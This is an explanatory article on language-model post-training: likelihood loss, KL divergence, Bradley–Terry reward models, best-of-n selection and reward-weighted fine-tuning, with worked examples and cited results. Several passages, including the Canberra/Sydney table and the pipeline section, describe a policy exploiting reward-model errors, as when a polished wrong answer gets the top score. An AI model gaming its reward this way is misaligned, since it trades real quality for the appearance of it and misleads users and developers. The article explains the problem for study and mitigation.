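# Why likelihood training cannot express a preference between answers, and how reward models and best-of-n selection go wrong

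## What are likelihood training, reward models and best-of-n selection?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it to reproduce existing text, and it learns grammar, facts and style from this likelihood training. Reproducing text is different from answering well, so developers usually add a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a number meant to represent its quality. They can use that number to train the language model further, or they can leave the model unchanged and use best-of-n selection, in which it writes n answers to the same question and the user sees the one with the highest number.

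### A distribution over responses

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which reports some of the first experiments of this kind, used a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, stopping when it draws a special token that marks the end.

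Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole response. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁ to yₘ,

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁…yₘ₋₁).

So a network that only predicts the next token also assigns a probability to every possible response to any prompt. Researchers call a language model viewed this way a policy, written π. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. Here, one complete response usually counts as one action.

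These products get small very fast. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, although the model was nearly sure of every step. Logarithms turn the product into a sum and are easier to handle, and the standard training loss is simply that sum with its sign reversed:

SFT loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

A token that the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 1/2 adds 0.69, and one with probability 1/100 adds 4.6. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over all the example text. This loss is called likelihood loss, or cross-entropy.

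Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the second round of likelihood training. The first round, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text and produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since quiz questions tend to come in lists. For SFT, developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model on them. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it normally leaves out the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict users' questions. Even when the examples are excellent, the loss has no term for the quality of a response. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*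 that the loss does not distinguish between making up a fact and picking the wrong synonym.

### KL divergence

Much of what follows depends on how far one policy has moved from another. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL divergence for short. For two distributions P and Q over the same responses it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

with the sum running over all responses y. In words: draw responses from P, and average how much more probable (on a log scale) each one is under P than under Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q agree everywhere. Nobody can sum over every possible response, so in practice developers estimate the average from samples, which needs nothing more than the log-probabilities that the two models give to the sampled text.

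KL divergence is often called "KL distance", although it isn't a true distance because its value depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose P gives two possible responses, A and B, probability 0.5 each, while Q gives A 0.99 and B 0.01. Then KL(P ‖ Q) is about 1.61 nats and KL(Q ‖ P) is about 0.64. KL(P ‖ Q) is larger because it averages the log probability ratio over samples from P, and half of those are B, which Q makes very unlikely. KL(Q ‖ P) averages over samples from Q, which are nearly all A, and the two probabilities of A differ by less than a factor of two.

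The same asymmetry matters when one of the distributions is a model in training. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), heavily penalizes a model that hardly ever gives responses the target contains, so a model trained to minimize it spreads its probability to cover everything in the target. Likelihood training minimizes forward KL. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) expresses pretraining as minimizing the KL divergence from the data to the model, which differs from the likelihood loss only by a constant that training cannot change. Reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), is averaged over the model's own samples. It penalizes responses that the model gives and the target nearly excludes, but a response that the model never gives adds nothing directly to the penalty, however common it is in the target.

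### Preferences and reward models

A reward model needs a different kind of training data, usually preference data. This data shows which of two or more responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or another AI model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from a public dataset. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The human judge preferred the second answer.

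People are asked to compare answers rather than score them because they struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler and colleagues found when they tried this early on. Choosing between two answers is also much easier than writing a good one. But as Lambert points out, a preference shows only that the chosen response is better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. Judges also disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that any two of the trained labelers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed about 73% of the time.

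A model of such data therefore has to predict probabilities and not certainties. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ depends on the difference between the two scores alone:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

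The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The score difference is the log odds of winning. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, so the level of the scores means nothing by itself and developers can put the zero wherever they like. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the responses their labelers had written averaged 0.

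Fitting a reward model means choosing the network's weights so that the recorded verdicts become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the chosen response leads by 3, the loss is about 0.05. If it trails by 3, the loss is about 3.05, and training raises its score relative to the other response's. This loss is again a negative log-likelihood, but of judges' verdicts rather than of text. Liu and colleagues observe that when the score is a linear function of fixed features, fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

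The reward model is normally a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer outputs a single number for the prompt and response together, instead of a probability for every token. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. Labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

A scorer is anything that gives a response a number for use in training or selection, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests on code. The number is supposed to measure the response's true quality, but a reward model is estimated from a limited set of comparisons, so its scores are sometimes wrong.

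### Training on the score, or selecting by it

Reinforcement learning uses the scorer to change the policy. The program draws a response from the current policy, the reward model scores it, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring ones less so. Developers seldom pursue the score alone. The standard objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

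E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of responses drawn from π, over the prompts in the training set. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, which is the policy before preference tuning and usually the product of SFT. The coefficient β sets how much score is subtracted per nat of KL divergence. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, leaving it less free to increase the score. The policy in training comes first in the KL term, so the penalty is large when it produces responses that the reference model would almost never have given.

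According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one type of response and keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues, who applied the method to continuing stories in a given style, also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labelers judged only style.

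The method worked well early on. When Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preferences to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger with only supervised training, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from length, since the preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, but most of it remained after correcting for length.

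Best-of-n selection requires none of this training. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines it as drawing n independent responses to a prompt from the reference model, scoring each, and returning the one with the highest score. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the reference model. As n grows, the average score of the returned response rises and the output moves further from what the reference model would typically write. So n controls the strength of optimization, roughly as β does in reinforcement learning, except that a larger n makes it stronger and a larger β makes it weaker.

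Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model's weights. But the whole procedure gives each response a definite probability of being returned, so it is also a policy, and we can measure its KL divergence from the reference model and compare it with that of a trained policy. Each time it is used, it has to generate and score n responses to return one. A related method, rejection sampling, does this extra work only once, then keeps the top-scored responses and runs SFT on them.

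In a typical pipeline, pretraining comes first, SFT second and preference tuning third. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Current pipelines commonly add reinforcement learning on tasks where a checker, a program, scores the response against a known answer or a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, puts that stage last. The order is not settled, though, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for an open model, leaves the learned reward model until the end so that the policy has less time to exploit its errors. Developers often go through several rounds. Best-of-n can follow any of these stages and is applied when the model answers questions.

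### A small example

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and, as a simplification, the reference model can give only three responses. The first is just "Sydney". The second is "Canberra". The third is a fluent, well-organized paragraph that also gives Sydney as the answer, with an invented account of how parliament chose it.

| Response | Probability under the reference model | True quality | Reward-model score |
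|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wrong answer ("Sydney") | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer ("Canberra") | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
| Polished wrong answer (the paragraph on Sydney) | 0.01 | 0 | 2 |

True quality here is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward model rightly ranks the correct answer above the plain wrong one. Its only mistake is to rank the polished wrong answer above both, and the reference model gives that answer once in a hundred tries.

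## Why can matching a distribution not tell a model which answer is better?

Likelihood training pushes a model to give each response the probability it has in the training data. Quality affects that probability only to the extent that people write good responses more often than bad ones.

### The loss depends only on frequencies

Take a single prompt, and let p(y) be the share of the responses to it in the training data that are y. Averaged over the data, the likelihood loss of a policy π is −Σ p(y) log π(y). Adding and subtracting log p(y) inside the sum splits this into two parts:

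expected loss = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / π(y)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π).

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which measures how varied the responses are, and training cannot change it. The other part is the forward KL divergence from the data to the model. It is zero only when the two match exactly, so the policy with the lowest loss reproduces the data's proportions. The speed of learning can also depend on proportions alone. In *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a theoretical analysis of training over a set of reasoning patterns, the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of squared gaps between each pattern's share of the data and its probability under the model.

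Suppose people answer the question about Australia's capital in the proportions shown in the earlier table, so the reference model already matches its data. We can compare it with a model that nearly always answers "Canberra".

| | Matches the data | Nearly always "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Sydney" | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "Canberra" | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the paragraph on Sydney | 0.01 | 0.01 |
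| Expected loss, in nats | 0.72 | 2.82 |
| Correct answers if Canberra is the capital | 39% | 98% |
| Correct answers if Sydney is the capital | 61% | 2% |

The model that is right 98% of the time has almost four times the loss of the one that is right 39% of the time.

The last row swaps the quality labels. Suppose Sydney had become the capital, but people still wrote the same responses in the same proportions. Both Sydney responses would now be correct, and "Canberra" would be wrong. Every number that enters the loss would stay the same, and so would the gradient, the derivatives that determine how each training step changes the weights. Training would therefore take the same steps and end at the same policy. A larger network or more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the responses and their frequencies are the same in both worlds.

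A real language model's training data probably also include atlases and encyclopedias, and the model might well answer "Canberra" every time to a different prompt. But if 60% of the text that follows the original prompt is "Sydney", the loss on that prompt is lowest when the model answers "Sydney" 60% of the time, whatever else it has learned.

Developers can also change how they sample. At temperature 0, a common setting, the program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Stiennon and colleagues used temperature 0 to generate the summaries for their final human evaluations because it worked better than higher temperatures. That makes sense if good answers resemble each other and mistakes vary. But when the most common answer is a misconception, temperature 0 lowers accuracy. In the example, it returns "Sydney" every time, so accuracy falls from 39% to zero.

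### What demonstrations can convey

SFT still improves models a great deal. The forward-KL identity shows that it does so by matching the model to the data's distribution, which developers control by choosing the data. If an editor deletes every wrong answer about Australia's capital before training, only "Canberra" remains, and a model that matches the data is always right. If Sydney were the capital, the editor would have deleted different answers. The quality labels therefore affect the outcome through the editor's choices, even though the loss is unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a curated dataset as an implicit reward from human selection. Once an example is in the dataset, SFT gives it the same weight as any other.

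*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses this to defend SFT against the view that imitation is inherently weak. The examples in the supervised loss can come from human experts, but also from a stronger model, solutions found by a long search, or samples that passed a checker. Li and Liu find that the score that leads to the same final distribution is, up to a scale factor, the logarithm of a response's probability in the demonstrations divided by its probability under the starting model. With the unedited data on Australia, this implied score is zero for all three responses. After the editor's deletions, it is log(1/0.39), about 0.94, for "Canberra" and minus infinity for the others.

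That implied score still measures frequency, and it provides no information about behavior that the demonstrations lack. Li and Liu note that the supervised loss gives no signal for discovering a behavior when the data contain no positive evidence of it. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* says that imitation can teach a model what people can demonstrate but not what they can only judge, and that a model trained to imitate can at best become as good as its demonstrator. This holds if "demonstrator" means whatever process produced and filtered the data. For example, an edited collection of a mediocre writer's best work sets a higher standard than the writer usually meets.

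Demonstrations have another drawback, which shows up when updates are small. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) observe that a demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter. A worked solution to a math problem contains the reasoning that leads to the answer, but also a choice of wording, layout and variable names, and the likelihood loss covers all of it. They therefore hypothesize that a model has to store much more information under SFT than under reinforcement learning to achieve the same gain.

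To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, with only a handful of trainable parameters. With 13 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91% accuracy and SFT reached 83%, from a baseline of 76%. With 120, they reached 95% and 84%. SFT could learn the task, but it needed far more parameters and did best with at least a million. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the missing reward, because SFT used ready-made answers while reinforcement learning used the model's own samples. Morris and colleagues note that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs. Elsewhere, the paper gives the untrained model's score as 88%, a figure from earlier work, so the gap between the two methods is more reliable than either method's gain over the baseline.

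### Training on the model's own samples

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the training text. If a developer samples responses from the current policy and raises the log-probability of each one without attaching a score, then on average the policy doesn't change, and the model becomes no more confident in its habits.

The reason is that probabilities sum to one. Whatever the network's weights θ are, Σ π(y) = 1, so the gradient of this sum with respect to the weights is zero: Σ ∇π(y) = 0. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), or ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y). Substituting this into the sum,

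E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0, for responses y drawn from π.

The forward-KL identity gives the same result. Here the data distribution is the model's own distribution, so the divergence is already at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is also zero.

We can check this on the example by giving each of the three responses a logit, an unrestricted number that the network outputs. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. As the logit of "Canberra" rises, the log-probability of "Canberra" rises at a rate of 1 − 0.39 = 0.61, and that of each other response falls at a rate of 0.39. "Canberra" comes up in 39% of samples, so the average rate is 0.39 × 0.61 − 0.61 × 0.39 = 0. The averages for the other two logits are also zero: 0.60 × 0.40 − 0.40 × 0.60 for the plain "Sydney" and 0.01 × 0.99 − 0.99 × 0.01 for the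 paragraph. If the developer first multiplies each sample's gradient by the response's true quality, only the "Canberra" samples contribute, and the average for the "Canberra" logit becomes 0.39 × 0.61, or about 0.24, so training on the same samples now makes the correct answer more likely.

Each score has to multiply the gradient of its own response. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the identity in a proof to discard every term that multiplies one sample's score by the gradient of another, independent sample, because those terms average to zero.

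*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) describes the unscored case as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every response, which "clearly shouldn't change the policy". The paper applies this to SPIN, which treats demonstrations as preferred responses and the model's own samples as rejected ones. But in a linear variant of SPIN, the term that lowers the probability of the model's samples averages to zero, so the expected update is exactly that of SFT.

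A gradient term that averages zero still adds noise to each batch. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied an easy mistake in implementing the KL penalty. If a developer adds the penalty's log ratio, log π(y) − log π_ref(y), directly to the loss for each sample, automatic differentiation does not account for how changing the weights changes which responses are sampled. The penalty's average gradient is then the average of ∇ log π(y), which is zero, so on average the penalty does not move the model toward the reference model. Shah and colleagues trained two models on math problems this way, with four values of β. Where training stayed stable, the results resembled those with no penalty. But training often became unstable, including at three of the four settings for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They suggest that the term adds enough variance to disrupt training.

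The identity also requires samples from the exact current policy. Large training runs often use responses from a slightly older version of the model, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that the same calculation then gives a biased gradient unless the developer corrects for the difference. By the forward-KL identity, uncorrected likelihood training on these samples pulls the model back toward the older version.

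Sampling at a low temperature breaks the condition too. *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?* (2026) shows, with a simple bell-curve model, that training the model on a sharpened version of its own samples makes the curve narrower. This helps if the curve was too wide to begin with and hurts if it was too narrow, and the sampling method doesn't determine which is the case. Similarly, self-training of this kind makes common answers more common, which is an improvement only where the common answer is right. For the question about Australia, a temperature of 0.5 squares the three probabilities and rescales them, which gives "Sydney" 0.70 and "Canberra" 0.30. A model trained on these samples moves toward the new proportions, so its accuracy falls from 39% toward 30%.

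Morris and colleagues argue that without rewards, a model's samples contain no useful information for improving at the task, no matter how many are drawn. All the useful information comes from the rewards, and a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per sample. They drew four samples per problem on GSM8K, so each problem supplied at most four bits per round.

### The gradient for a single token

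Likelihood training works on one token at a time, and its indifference to quality shows up there as well. Let zⱼ be the logit of token j and pⱼ its probability. If the next token in the training text is t, the loss at that position is

−log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Differentiating with respect to any logit gives

∂loss / ∂zⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ,

where yⱼ is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for every other token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) pictures this gradient as an arrow from the model's prediction to the label. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative.

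Suppose each word is one token and the training text is "This mushroom is poisonous". After the first three words, the model gives "poisonous" a probability of 0.7, "toxic" 0.1 and "edible" 0.1, with the rest spread over other words. The derivative of the loss is −0.3 for the logit of "poisonous", so training raises that logit. It is 0.1 for both "toxic" and "edible", so training lowers their logits by the same amount, even though "toxic" means the same as "poisonous" and "edible" could get someone killed. The loss depends only on the probability of "poisonous", so it would stay at 0.36 if all the remaining probability moved to "edible".

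In a large body of text written by people who know about mushrooms, the next word will be "toxic" more often than "edible". The model then learns to give "toxic" a higher probability, but only because it appears more often.

This gradient also shows that cross-entropy penalizes every token other than the answer, regardless of how bad the token is. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) makes the common claim that cross-entropy gives no direct penalty to the logits of these tokens, because yⱼ is zero for them. Only the answer's log-probability appears in the loss, but it contains a sum over all the logits, and through this sum every other token gets a downward push equal to its probability.

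A pilot experiment by Hong and colleagues seems at first to contradict this. They trained OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset, and tracked the log-probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. The two rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

The rejected responses can become more likely even though training penalizes alternative tokens, because it does so only at positions in the chosen response. A rejected response departs from the chosen one at some token, and every later token follows a context that isn't in the training text. The probabilities of those later tokens change only because the network uses the same weights for all text. A pretrained model initially puts much of its probability on text that looks nothing like an assistant's reply, so learning to write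 replies makes both good and bad ones more likely and other text less likely. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in current systems, but it does show that training on good examples alone need not make bad ones less likely. Hong and colleagues addressed this by adding a term to the loss that contrasts the two responses.

### Evidence from summarization

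Stiennon and colleagues named three causes for the mismatch between likelihood and quality. First, the loss treats important and unimportant errors alike. Second, a model has to put probability on all the human demonstrations, including the poor ones. Third, a model in use continues its own text, which differs from the human text it learned to continue, and this distributional shift can lower quality. A model that matched the data perfectly would avoid the first and third problems, since it would make no errors beyond those of the human writers and its text would look just like theirs, but it would still put probability on the poor demonstrations.

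Poor demonstrations can be a serious problem even in widely used data. Researchers had long trained summarizers on CNN and Daily Mail articles, using the bullet-point highlights from the news sites as reference summaries. Labelers gave these references an average of 5.54 out of 7 and gave the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Much of that difference came from length, but the opening sentences still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after correcting for it. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. A model that matched these references perfectly would also add unsupported claims.

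For the Reddit summaries, a perfect copy of the human writers would win half of its comparisons with them. The large supervised model came close to half, at 43%, while a feedback-trained model a tenth of its size reached 61%. Imitation alone could exceed half, because the models generated all their summaries at temperature 0. In separate ratings, labelers gave the top score of 7 to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model, 20% of those from a supervised model of the same size, and 23% of the human references. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two models in the comparisons with references.

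These results don't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. The feedback-trained models had about 65,000 comparisons to learn from, which took labelers thousands of hours. In a fair test, labelers would have spent the same hours writing excellent summaries for SFT, but Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run one because it would have cost too much. Labelers hired for the project also both supplied the training comparisons and judged the final summaries, so the feedback-trained models had learned the preferences of the people who would grade them.

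A more direct test is to score answers by their likelihood. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries written by the same model and checked how often a labeler preferred the one that a supervised model gave the higher probability. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The supervised model and the reward model in this table both have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Log-probability agrees with labeler | Reward model agrees with labeler | Two labelers agree |
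|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 62% | 71% | 69% |
| 6.7B supervised | 54% | 70% | 71% |
| 6.7B trained on feedback | 47% | 62% | 60% |

Likelihood carries some information about quality in the first row, as it should if people tend to write decent summaries. By the last row, it carries no useful information. The pairs there are harder to judge, as the lower agreement among labelers shows, but the reward model still does clearly better than chance. Making the supervised model larger didn't reliably make its log-probabilities a better guide to quality.

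Length is part of the problem. Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, and log-probability was higher for the longer summary in only 26% to 30% of pairs, while labelers preferred the longer summary in 54% to 57%. Correcting for length might have improved the agreement somewhat, but Stiennon and colleagues don't report a correction for this test.

### Could people mark the bad tokens?

One reasonable objection to building a reward model and running reinforcement learning on it is that many errors have an exact location, so people could mark the faulty tokens instead. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the error is the last word, and anyone who knows the answer could highlight it. Developers could then raise the log-probability of tokens that people marked as good and lower that of tokens marked as bad. This would train the language model directly on people's judgments, without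 first training a second network to predict them. In Stiennon and colleagues' set-up, by contrast, the reward model scores only the complete summary, and reinforcement learning has to determine which tokens contributed to the score.

The mushroom example shows that such training can work. Suppose an annotator marks "edible" as bad and leaves "toxic" alone. Hong and colleagues describe a suitable existing loss, the unlikelihood penalty, which earlier researchers used to stop models from repeating themselves. It adds −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is that token's probability. With this term, the derivative for "edible" doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 and the one for "toxic" drops from 0.1 to 0.09, so training pushes down the dangerous word, "edible", more than twice as hard as the harmless "toxic".

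But the marks are themselves a preference signal. If Sydney were the capital, annotators would mark "Canberra" instead, and both the loss and its gradient would change, which plain likelihood training can't achieve. The objection therefore doesn't weaken the argument about likelihood, but it is relevant to whether a preference signal has to pass through a reward model and reinforcement learning.

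It has some force on that question, since a mark on one word is more specific than a verdict on a whole summary. But annotators can't mark some faults, such as omissions, because they don't occur at any particular place in the text. Stiennon and colleagues found that the feedback-trained models improved most in coverage, meaning how much of a post's important information the summary included. Marks also apply only to text that someone has read. As training changes the model, it makes different mistakes, so either annotators have to mark the new output or developers have to train another model to predict where the marks would go. That second model would again be a learned scorer, this time for tokens.

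## What must be added for a likelihood loss to carry a preference?

Likelihood training produces the same policy whether Canberra or Sydney is Australia's capital, because answer quality affects neither the data nor the loss. To change that, developers can use quality to choose training examples, weight them, compare them in pairs, or define a different distribution for the model to match. All of these methods still work by raising or lowering log-probabilities. This section assumes for now that each answer's score equals its true quality.

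### Filtering the training data

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers run SFT only on the model's own high-scoring responses. Training on all the samples would leave the model unchanged on average, so any improvement comes from discarding the low-scoring ones. Discarding the wrong answers about Australia's capital has the same effect as the editor's deletions.

Reward-weighted SFT still matches the model to a distribution. Let μ(y) be the probability of sampling a response y and R(y) its reward, which is zero for discarded responses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that the target distribution is proportional to μ(y)R(y). If every response has the same reward, the target is just μ.

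Filtered SFT also raises a lower bound on the average reward, as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves for rewards of 1 and 0. With samples from the reference model,

E_π[R] = E_ref[(π / π_ref) R] ≥ E_ref[R (1 + log π − log π_ref)],

because u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u. On the right-hand side, only R log π depends on the policy in training, and its average is the log-likelihood of the samples that passed.

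In the example, the average reward is the accuracy, and the bound is 0.39 × (1 + log(accuracy / 0.39)). Both start at 0.39. When accuracy reaches 0.83, the bound is 0.68, and when accuracy reaches 1, the bound is 0.76. The bound gets looser as the policy moves away from the model that generated the samples. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes one remedy, iw-SFT, which weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the reference model. Developers can also draw new samples from the updated model and filter again.

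Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, resampled at every step. Their program drew a batch of responses, for example 16, kept the one with the highest reward-model score, and took one training step on the loss

KL(kept responses ‖ π) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The first term of the SuperHF loss is the ordinary likelihood loss on the kept responses, up to a constant. The second penalizes the model for assigning low probability to responses that the original model gives. Mukobi and colleagues compared SuperHF with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on models built from LLaMA-7B. In 100 runs with varied settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged, while SuperHF stayed stable. The reward rose in 15% of the PPO runs and 85% of the SuperHF runs. Their PPO code was a modified version of one open-source library, so other implementations might be more stable.

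### Weighting each response

Filtering gives each response a weight of 0 or 1. The policy gradient, the basis of most reinforcement learning for language models, allows any weight. The average score of a policy is Σ π(y) r(y), and ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y), so

∇E[r(y)] = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = E[r(y) ∇ log π(y)], for y drawn from π.

SFT and reinforcement learning both use the vector ∇ log π(y). Reinforcement learning multiplies it by the score. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that SFT instead gives every demonstration a weight of 1.

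SFT also takes its responses from a dataset rather than the current policy, but it can be rewritten as a policy gradient on the model's own samples. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a reward of 1 for a sample that exactly matches the demonstration and 0 for any other, divided by the model's probability of producing that sample. If the demonstration is "Canberra", its weight is 1/0.39, or about 2.6. If it is the paragraph on Sydney, its weight is 1/0.01, or 100.

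Gan and colleagues' conclusion that SFT is prone to exploding gradients seems too strong, because the small chance of drawing the response cancels the large weight, and the derivative for a single logit is never larger than 1. But the rewriting shows that SFT pushes hard toward demonstrations that the model would almost never have produced. The DFT method removes this effect by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. These weights depend on the model's existing probabilities, not on whether an answer is good, so on the unedited data about Australia DFT would favor "Sydney".

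Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline from the score, typically the average score for the prompt, and uses the result, called the advantage, as the weight. Since the unweighted gradient averages to zero over the model's own samples, the subtraction doesn't change the average update, but it can make the update much less noisy. With a baseline of 0.39, "Canberra" has a weight of 0.61 and each wrong answer has a weight of −0.39. The average update to the "Canberra" logit is still 0.24, but its variance from sample to sample falls from 0.089 to 0.012.

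GRPO, a popular algorithm for training on math and code, draws a group of responses to each prompt and uses the group's average score as the baseline. If every response is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect on training. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that GRPO benefits mainly from skipping these prompts rather than from normalizing rewards. In their tests, plain filtering was competitive with both GRPO and PPO.

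Wen and colleagues applied the baseline to SFT by having the model attempt each problem twice and multiplying the loss on the expert solution by one minus the success rate. This concentrates training on problems the model can't yet solve. They trained small Qwen3 models on 10,000 multiple-choice questions. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on 500 math problems rose from 56.4% to 57.4%, while ordinary SFT lowered it to 52.2% and GRPO raised it to 59.4%. The weight on the loss is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it can't make one answer preferable to another, and the preference still comes from the choice of expert solution.

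GFT compares responses to the same prompt. Each group contains one expert demonstration, three responses from a larger model and four of the model's own. A response's weight is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Gan and colleagues trained with GFT on 10,000 problems, or 80,000 responses, and with SFT on 100,000 single demonstrations. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 46.5% to 70.5% with GFT, 66.0% with GRPO and 60.7% with SFT. Adding the larger model's solutions to the SFT data made almost no difference, so those solutions alone don't explain the gain. With DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, however, GFT reached 44.8% on MATH, below SFT's 46.5%.

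### Learning from wrong answers

Subtracting the same constant from every weight doesn't change the average update when the responses are fresh samples from the current policy, even if some weights become negative. But negative weights can ruin the model when it trains on a fixed set of responses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RIFT* that the loss −r log π(y) has no lower limit when r is negative, because log π(y) falls without limit as π(y) approaches zero. For a single token with probability p, the downward push on its logit is proportional to 1 − p, so it is strongest when p is close to zero.

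RIFT keeps the logarithm for good responses and replaces log π(y) with π(y) for bad ones. For a single token with probability p, the gradient on the token's logit is then proportional to p(1 − p), so it shrinks as p approaches zero. The published formula uses the probability of the whole response, which is tiny for any long solution, so the penalty has little effect on long solutions unless the code applies it token by token.

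To test RIFT, Liu and colleagues had each model write eight solutions to each of 3,000 MATH problems. They gave correct solutions a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of −0.2. SFT and DFT used the dataset's own solutions instead. The table gives average accuracy on seven math benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 29.0% |
| SFT | 24.3% | 28.4% |
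| DFT | 33.1% | 36.2% |
| SFT on the model's correct solutions | 25.6% | 45.8% |
| DPO, a method that compares pairs | 31.0% | 40.7% |
| RIFT | 37.0% | 48.7% |

RIFT beat training on correct solutions alone by 11.4 points for the smaller model. In the five other combinations of model and training set, the gain was 1.8 to 3.9 points. The wrong answers may not account for all of these gains, because training on correct solutions alone used a learning rate five times as high. DFT also beat that baseline for the smaller model, although it used neither scores nor wrong answers.

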